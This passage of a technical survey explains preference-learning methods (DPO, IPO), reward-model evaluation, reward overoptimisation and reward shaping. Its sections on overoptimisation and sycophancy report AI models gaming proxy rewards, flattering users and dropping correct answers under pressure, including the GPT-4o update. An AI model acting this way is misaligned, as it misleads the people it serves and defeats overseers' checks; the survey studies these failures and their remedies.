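IPO's loss is therefore lowest when the gap between the two log ratios equals a fixed target, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In the worked example the gap is 2 + 3 = 5. With τ = 0.1 the target is also 5, so IPO's loss is zero and training on this pair would stop.

The next table compares the gaps that minimise each loss when many raters judge the same two answers, with β and τ both at 0.1:

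| Raters who prefer the first answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

The case in the last row is common because many datasets have only one label per pair, so each pair, taken alone, looks unanimous. DPO then depends on early stopping and on conflicting answers to similar prompts to keep the gap finite. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

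IPO's fixed target can leave the policy more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model is e⁸ times as likely to write the rejected answer. If the target is 5, training to zero loss raises the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by 5, so the rejected answer is still e³, or about 20, times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference model's log-odds for the rejected answer exceed the target. A smaller τ raises the target, but it also weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model on every other pair.

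*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, as special cases of one general loss, so they differ mainly in how strongly they keep training the policy toward the preferred answer once it already favours that answer.

### Preferred answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log ratios of −10 and −15 give the same loss as +2 and −3, but in the first case the policy is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference to write the preferred answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of both DPO and IPO, which control the ratio between two answers but do not keep each answer's own probability close to the reference.

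The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones that nobody compared. Suppose the reference gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.4 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.04 and 0.0004. The gap between their log probabilities has grown from 0 to 4.6, so the loss has fallen, but 96 percent of the policy's answers are now neither of the two. This can happen because the two answers often share much of their wording, so an update that makes one less likely can also make the other less likely.

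Two-stage training samples answers from the policy and penalises those that the reference would rarely produce, so it can detect a shift towards such answers. DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so it lacks this check. A simple repair is to add the ordinary supervised loss, −ln π(y⁺|x), which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. With too much weight on this term, the method just imitates the preferred answers, and such imitation barely improved the summaries in Rafailov and colleagues' tests.

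### Training on someone else's answers

Ideally, the answers in a DPO dataset come from the reference model, but developers often want to reuse public comparisons of another model's answers. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the preferred answers, so that it at least gives them a reasonable probability.

This does not help once the policy moves away from the data. If the policy develops a new fault, such as padding every answer with apologies, the dataset may contain no pair that shows it, and further training on the same pairs will not correct it. The Pong player trained only on comparisons of early play had a similar problem. DPO also does not use prompts without comparisons, whereas PPO trained on extra unlabelled forum posts in the summarisation test.

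The usual remedy is online training. The current policy generates two new answers to a prompt, a judge picks one, and the developer applies the DPO or IPO loss to the new pair. This requires a judgment for every pair. If a reward model or another language model provides it, the method still depends on a separate model for its labels, though not for the policy update, and can inherit that model's errors.

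### Contrastive preference learning

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, which does not suit robot tasks, where the clips being compared contain many actions and start in different places. Contrastive preference learning extends DPO to such tasks by assuming that people compare clips by their regret. A clip's regret is minus the sum of the advantages, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), of its actions.

The method assumes a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus, with weight α, for keeping the policy random. In this setting the best policy and the advantage have a simple relation:

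advantage of action a in state s = α ln π\*(a|s)

Putting the sum of these terms in place of the return in the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers the first clip:

P = σ(α Σ ln π(a|s) over the first clip − α Σ ln π(a|s) over the second clip)

Suppose two clips have three steps each and α is 1. The policy gives a probability of 0.8 to every action in the first clip. It gives the same probability to the first two actions in the second clip, but only 0.1 to the last, in which the robot drives onto the rug. The sums of the log probabilities are −0.67 and −2.75, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is 89 percent. If the rater prefers the first clip, training makes the policy even less likely to drive onto the rug from that position.

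The algorithm therefore never has to estimate V\*, which takes a lot of computation in the regret model. It can also learn from recorded clips without running the robot. However, it depends heavily on the regret model being right, and like DPO, its loss depends only on differences between the two options being compared. The loss can therefore fall even if the policy gives less probability to the actions in both clips, and the robot can start doing things that nobody has seen.

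### Preferences that run in circles

A utility function always puts options in order, but a group's preferences may have no consistent order. Suppose 40 percent of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, another 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X, and 20 percent Z, X, Y. Each rater is consistent, but 60 percent prefer X to Y, 80 percent prefer Y to Z, and 60 percent prefer Z to X.

If raters see every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks Y first because it wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average. Yet a chatbot that always answered Y would lose to one that always answered X. Nash methods, named after the equilibrium in game theory, search instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues note that older research on choosing from comparisons called such a policy the "von Neumann winner". In this example, the policy answers X 60 percent of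 the time and Y and Z 20 percent each, and it wins exactly half of its comparisons against any of the three.

IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, and according to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), it can represent such circular preferences. Ordinary IPO does not necessarily find the Nash policy, however, because it compares answers with those from a fixed opponent. If that opponent gives all three answers equally often, for example, Y is again the best reply. Finding the Nash policy requires an opponent that changes as the policy does. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm designed to find the Nash policy.

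It is less clear whether a developer should want that policy, since one user in five would get answer Z even though 80 percent of raters prefer Y. If the circle exists only because different groups want different things, finding out which group each user belongs to would serve users better than a random mixture.

### Direct training or a reward model

DPO and two-stage training lead to the same policy if comparisons are unlimited, the model is perfectly flexible and raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The choice between them therefore depends on how well each method performs with limited data, how much computation it needs and how well its algorithm works in practice.

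*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as easier to implement and more stable than RLHF. DPO training resembles ordinary supervised learning, so a small team with a fixed set of comparisons can run it without building a reinforcement learning system. Early results support DPO as a strong baseline for this use, but its inventors ran those tests, on models that are small by today's standards.

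The main argument for a reward model, which predates language models, is that it can score behaviour nobody has compared, although Wirth and colleagues note that the model's approximation errors then affect the policy. Judging an answer may also be easier to learn than writing a good one. If so, a reward model would generalise further from the same comparisons than a policy trained on them directly.

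Large developers still often train online with reward models, as in the preference stages of Nemotron-Cascade 2 and GLM-5. This shows that the added complexity is worthwhile for some well-funded projects, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because those systems also differ in their data, judges and computing budgets. Comparing offline DPO with online PPO has a similar flaw, since it changes both the loss and the source of the answers. Comparing online DPO with PPO, using the same judge and the same number of new answers, would show how much the loss itself matters.

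DPO or IPO is the sensible first choice for a developer who has a fixed dataset and a policy that needs only modest changes. A reward model becomes more attractive when the policy has to improve well beyond the answers that people compared, and the developer can keep collecting comparisons of the policy's new behaviour.

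## Checking a reward model and spotting when the policy exploits it

A reward model can have errors that don't show up in its training loss. The easier checks use previously collected behaviour, and the check that takes the most work is having people judge the trained policy.

### Held-out comparisons

The easiest check is to keep some comparisons out of training and count how often the reward model scores the rater's preferred answer higher. The result means little unless the developer knows how noisy the labels are. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate noisy labels from known scores. 33.6 percent of the labels contradicted those scores, so even a perfect reward model would predict only about 66 percent of them correctly.

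Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also reward different things. On a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, a preference model with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72 percent of raters' choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reached 71.3 percent on the same kind of data with a logistic regression on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was. The two models would probably give different scores to an unusual answer.

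Held-out comparisons usually come from the same raters and policies as the training data. If every rater overlooks a fault, a reward model is more accurate on these comparisons when it doesn't penalize that fault. And a model that correctly predicts every answer about the room's three routes can still assign the wrong reward to a fourth route that the robot discovers later.

### RewardBench 2

Benchmarks test reward models on answers whose quality somebody has checked. RewardBench was the first widely used one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used for training.

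*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and is counted as correct only if it scores the one correct answer highest, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so models are less likely to have trained on them.

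The benchmark has six domains: factuality, maths, safety, precise instructions, focus and ties. "Precise instructions" adds constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", and "focus" tests whether the reward model scores on-topic answers higher. "Ties" uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise a policy could gain more reward by switching from one right answer to another, such as from "blue" to "red", than by correcting a wrong answer.

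| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

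These scores date from 2025. Skywork's small specialised model had the best average, although Gemini was much better at maths. All of the models scored lowest on precise instructions.

How well benchmark scores predict later results depends on how the developer uses the reward model. One use is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models, 16 answers per prompt and seven standard tests, and the benchmark average correlated at 0.87 with the results.

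The benchmark score predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy with PPO on 17 different reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they were built from a different language model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top model itself. Other experiments, including some on robots, have also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward predicts little about the policy's final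 performance.

### Distances between reward functions

When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, a researcher can compare the learned reward with it directly. Training a policy on the learned reward and watching it is not enough, because the policy can behave correctly even when the reward is wrong. Suppose a robot's owner ranks three routes B, A, C, but the robot has learned B, C, A. It will take route B, as she wants, until someone blocks B, and then it will take the slow route C instead of A.

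One option is to correlate the returns that the two functions give to the same trips, and convert the correlation ρ into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the returns always rise and fall together and 1 if they are exact opposites. With true weights of w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5, routes A, B and C have returns of −7, −6 and −8. The weights fitted from twenty answers gave −7.98, −6.59 and −8.79, so ρ is 0.99 and the distance is 0.08. A reward that leaves out the rug gives −4, −6 and −8, so ρ and the distance are both 0.5.

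Potential shaping can distort this measure when trips start in different places, even though it never changes which policies are best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC to avoid the problem. It compares single steps instead of whole trips, and first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

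Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of the step, and the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any reward that shaping adds to a step appears in the average with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation distance between the standard forms over a chosen sample of steps.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They included a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except at one remote spot that gives more reward than the goal.

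| Reward function | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, both | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. EPIC correctly ranked the two learned rewards on every sample of steps, and the ranking of the trained policies was the same in a second maze with the wall moved. But EPIC rated Mirage as nearly perfect unless the sample combined random wandering with the expert's direct path, because neither alone often reached the trap, though a policy trained on Mirage did find it.

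The method also gives a loose bound on the true return lost by following the learned reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of a reward, and K is larger when the sample contains too few of the steps that the best policies take. Even with K = 1, rewards of size 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.07 guarantees only that the loss is at most 112, when the largest possible loss is 200. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound", a stricter requirement that measures the loss against the range of returns available in the environment. Calculating the distance exactly also requires the reward of every possible transition. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), this is feasible only in small environments, and elsewhere researchers have to estimate the distance from samples.

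Except on benchmarks, developers have no true reward to compare a learned reward with. They can still measure the distances between several learned rewards and look for clusters, but models trained on the same faulty labels will cluster too.

### Reading the top answers and asking people again

Before training a language model, a developer can have it write a thousand answers to a prompt, sort them by the reward model's score and read the best and worst. This takes an afternoon and often exposes crude errors, such as favouring very long answers. Correcting such an error may not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO-type methods and found that it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Reinforcement learning can also move the policy much further from its starting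 point than picking the best of a thousand answers does, so some high-scoring faults will not appear in the sample.

The most expensive check is to have people compare the trained policy's answers with those of an earlier version. It is the only check listed here that measures human preferences about the policy's current behaviour. It cannot catch faults in behaviour that raters don't see, or faults that they like.

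### Overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen policies get worse as their reward scores rose, but measuring this with human judges would have taken a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they treated as true quality.

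In both of their methods, best-of-n sampling and PPO, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score. Roughly, α measures how fast R rises at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data, and they differ between the methods.

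For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone: KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or picking the best of about 148 answers. Beyond that, picking from more answers gives a worse one, although its proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the curve beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

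The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak is at a KL (d²) of about 7.4. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so a KL of 4 does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The true gains are then smaller than the proxy gains, but they never become losses. Since the gold score fell, the proxy's errors must have been worse among the extreme answers that optimisation selects, or related to quality in some other way.

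Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the policy's peak quality, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### What later work changed

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. The 2024 paper on direct alignment found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is more certain than the exact formula.

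Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They treat the choice of an answer as picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution, whose expected value grows very slowly: the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

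where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9σ, and 300,000 allow 4.2σ. The formula also suggests a KL budget. With 3,000 comparisons the logarithm is 4.1, and going beyond that KL brings no further guaranteed room for improvement, only more risk.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 labels. Peak quality closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but ln M fitted nearly as well (0.990). The data clearly rule out quality growing in proportion to M or to the square root of M. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning; these experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool.

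Smooth average curves are also less useful for a single training run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short stories. A similar model served as the judge, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert. The expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred steps, but the point at which they did so varied a lot between runs. The correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's also fell during training, so checking the judge at the start is a poor guide to its accuracy at step 500.

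### Sycophancy

The labels in the gold-model experiments were right by definition, but human labels can be wrong in a consistent direction. A policy can exploit that error even if the reward model fits the raters perfectly. The best-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model gains people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. Assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it, and repeated a user's misattribution of a poem even though they could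 identify the real poet.

To see whether raters encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human comparisons, then used the descriptions to predict which answer people chose. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

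A small bias can have a large effect after training. Suppose that agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to 56 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A model that was equally likely to agree with or correct the user before training would then agree 92 percent of the time.

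Real training rewards several things at once, and its results are more mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. But the answers it selected were less truthful than those it selected when the prompt included a user asking for the truth. People and preference models usually preferred a correction to a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake, but not always.

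Newer evidence supports part of this explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints from five model families. They found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every checkpoint after it. Post-training includes supervised learning as well as learning from preferences, so this result doesn't show that raters alone are responsible. The study also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers have not measured whether people perceive these answers as sycophantic. That gap affects how to read the figures, because giving way to an objection is sometimes reasonable.

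On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The trial collected fresh human judgements of the trained policy, but it failed to catch the sycophancy because the users liked it. OpenAI later trained its models with a reward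 signal aimed at sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

### Which remedies work

**Fresh labels** have the best evidence, going back to the Pong experiments of 2017. Ye and Benton's recent version updates the judge with written expert feedback on the policy's latest answers. They measured what share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores each method achieved. For the story writer, training on the original judge alone achieved 8 percent of that improvement. Repeatedly fine-tuning the judge on the expert's feedback and scores achieved about 80 percent with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with 3 times fewer.

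The kind of label mattered as much as how recent it was. The policy overoptimised against a judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores within 200 steps of every update, even though that judge had as much data as the most successful one. Updating the judge's prompt instead of its weights stopped helping after the first round or two. These results come from one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model. Human experts may be less consistent.

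**Early stopping** prevents most of the damage if somebody notices in time that quality has peaked. In the runs that relied on it, Ye and Benton collected about 100 expert judgements every 50 training steps to see whether quality had fallen. These checks took up much of their labelling budget, but they were worthwhile because a policy trained past the peak was hard to repair. Early stopping can only preserve the best result that the current reward model can give.

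In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that **a stronger KL penalty** had much the same effect as stopping training sooner. At a given distance from the original policy, quality was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty is still convenient because it limits the policy without anyone watching the run, and Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a rough way to relax that limit as more labels are collected.

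Ensembles of reward models help somewhat. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining models, or scoring cautiously where the models are uncertain, reduced overoptimisation. According to the title of one of these studies, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

None of the four corrects a bias that the raters share. More thumbs-up ratings from the same users would have made the GPT-4o update's reward signal more precise, but it would still have rewarded flattery just as much. To reduce sycophancy, the developer has to change what gets rewarded, for example by showing raters the correct answer before they choose, or by separately scoring whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

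## Using advice about actions

Advice can tell a learner which action to take before it makes a mistake. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposed an early version of this idea, the Advice Taker, a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. McCarthy gave a talk on it in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, which describes a system that people could instruct with statements as well as commands. Advisers would need to know little about how the program worked, because it would draw the obvious conclusions from whatever they told it.

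According to Najar and Chetouani, the first advice-taking system played cards, and people gave it concepts, rules and heuristics written in the programming language LISP. Work on it led to the five-step scheme described earlier: request, represent, make usable, integrate and judge. Suppose the robot's owner says, "If the rug is ahead, turn left." The robot either asks for this advice or waits for it. It then represents the sentence as a condition and an action, and makes it usable by linking "rug ahead" to a camera reading and "turn left" to a motor command. To integrate the advice, it changes part of its learning process, such as the value it gives to turning left. Finally, it judges whether trips that follow the rule turn out better. Many systems merge the last three steps into one process, which Najar and Chetouani call shaping.

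### Rules beforehand and tips along the way

General advice contains everything the learner needs to apply it, so a person can give it before training starts. It may be a constraint ("never drive on the rug"), an if-then rule or a plan that lists the actions in order. Contextual advice, such as "turn left", is useful only if the learner knows which situation the person was looking at. This kind of advice can concern the next action or correct the last one ("you should have turned left").

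With a general rule, the owner doesn't have to keep watching, but she has to foresee the situations in which it will apply and know what the robot can sense. A rule about the rug is useless if the robot can't distinguish the rug from the floor. Tips are easier to give, but the robot has to work out when each one applies. If the owner says "left" at the edge of the rug, she may mean "left whenever there is a rug" or only "left at this spot". In fast tasks, the right moment to act may pass before she finishes speaking.

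The robot may also have to learn what a signal means. For example, the owner might make the same hand gesture in five places where the robot has already learned the best action. If turning left is best in four of them and going straight in one, a majority vote gives the gesture the meaning "left". The robot can then follow the gesture where it hasn't yet learned what to do. Najar and Chetouani also describe methods that update a gesture's meaning while the robot is learning the task. In one comparison, the method with the best compromise between performance and amount of computation applied each change in the robot's policy to the gesture's meaning as well.

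### Compiling rules into a network

*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, by Maclin and Shavlik, describes RATLE, a 1990s system in which a person watches the learner and occasionally types advice in a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. RATLE inserts this advice directly into the neural network that estimates the value of each action.

One piece of advice might be "If the rug is ahead and the left is clear, turn left." The system can add a unit to the network with one input for each condition, set to 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With a weight of 4 on each input and a threshold of 6, for example, the unit's output is σ(4 + 4 − 6) = 0.88 when both conditions hold and σ(4 − 6) = 0.12 when only one does. A positive connection from this unit to the output for "turn left" raises the value of turning left whenever the rule applies.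 Further reinforcement learning can adjust all these weights. If turning left keeps leading the robot into a dead end, training will weaken the connection.

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, report that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward, no matter when in training the learner received it. Later advice brought further gains, and the method did better than a naive way of using advice. These results concern good advice, so they don't show how quickly the learner recovers from a bad rule.

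Other systems kept the rules outside the network. One had a separate "advice unit" that added a constant to an action's value when a rule recommended it and subtracted the constant when a rule advised against it. A designer can easily switch such a rule off, but unlike RATLE, this system does not refine its rules through experience. Another group wrote advice as constraints on action values, such as "if the rug is ahead, the value of turning left is at least 1". They later replaced these with constraints of the form "prefer left to right", since a person is more likely to know how two actions rank than to know the value of either.

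### Four places where advice can enter

Let H(s, a) measure how strongly the person favours action a in state s, and let β be the weight on her input. Designers usually reduce β as training goes on.

| Where the input enters | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a) | The task that the learner is solving |
| Action values | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βH(s, a) | The learner's estimate of what each action is worth |
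| Policy | π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_H(a) | The probabilities of the actions, where π_R comes from the learner's rewards and π_H from the person |
| Action choice | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βH(s, a) | Only the next action |

Suppose the robot's reward leaves out the rug, so it values routes A, B and C at −4, −6 and −8. The owner tells it to take B, which the designer codes as H = 1 for B and −1 for the others, with β = 2. Adding the advice to the action values changes them to −6, −4 and −10, and the robot takes B. If the advice affects only the choice of action, the robot also takes B, but its stored values are still −4, −6 and −8, and it goes back to driving over the rug once β falls below 1. If the advice is added to the reward, the robot also comes to value any earlier action that leads to this choice.

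The person can also narrow the robot's options to a few actions, or the robot can follow her suggestion with a certain probability and its own policy otherwise. When actions are continuous, the robot can take a weighted average of her suggestion and its own choice. If it would steer 10 degrees right, she suggests 30 degrees left, and her advice has a weight of three quarters, it steers 20 degrees left. The robot can also follow whichever source is more confident, where confidence is the gap between the probabilities of that source's best and second-best actions.

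W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone compared eight ways of combining human feedback with a numeric reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues report in *Policy Shaping* that the two that consistently did best changed which action the learner chose without changing the reward. However, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that this may hold only when the person makes few errors and has enough influence over the learner.

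Their algorithm chooses one method for each episode, then uses the total reward to update the scores of that method and any others that would probably have chosen the same actions. Methods with higher scores are more likely to be chosen next. Yu and colleagues report that this worked better than relying on a single method, both with simulated teachers and with people. They had to keep the tasks small, because even on a five-by-five Pac-Man grid, one run with a person took an hour and a half on average.

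### Bonuses that send a learner in circles

Adding human input to the reward is risky because the learner may collect the bonus without doing the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the bonus while riding towards the goal on one half of each circle and received no penalty for riding away from it on the other half.

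The same could happen in the room. The robot loses 1 point for each step. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step that brings it closer to the goal. If the robot steps forward and then back, it loses 2 points and gains 3, so it ends up where it started with 1 more point. It can always gain more by repeating this before it finishes the trip.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that the potential shaping described earlier, which adds a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step, avoids this problem. If Φ is −3 times the smallest number of steps to the goal and γ = 1, a step closer still earns 3 points, but a step back now loses 3. Going back and forth therefore earns no net bonus, and the agent still loses 2 points.

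This works for any potential Φ because the terms cancel when the bonuses are added up over an episode of T steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In the room, the shortest route has 4 steps, so every completed trip gains 12 points in total, and the ranking of the routes stays the same. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), for any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which the learner can exploit it. A badly chosen potential can still slow learning down, according to the same slides.

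A good potential is close to V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. If it equals V\*, each step along the best route has a shaped reward of zero. For instance, if route B is best, its first step takes the robot from a value of −6 to −5, and the shaped reward is −1 + (−5) − (−6) = 0. Stepping back earns −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2. The robot can therefore tell a good step from a bad one without waiting for the end of the trip. Nobody knows V\* in advance, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's current estimate of the values as the potential, and proves that this converges when the learner stores its values in a table.

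Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose action values start at Φ. Potential-based advice therefore acts as a starting estimate that later experience can override.

People rarely give advice as a potential, which assigns a number to each state. Advice such as "turn left here" compares actions, and few owners could assign a number to each patch of floor. Occasional and sometimes wrong approval does not satisfy the condition either. When Griffith and colleagues converted "right" and "wrong" into rewards in the road-crossing game Frogger, the learner could get stuck in endless loops whenever the bonus was above 1 point. Their Pac-Man moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost drove it away.

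### When a grade works as advice

A grade does not specify which action to take, so it isn't advice in the narrow sense. But a grade of "wrong" rules out one action, and in a state with only two possible actions, that is equivalent to an instruction to take the other. The effect of a grade depends on how the algorithm interprets it.

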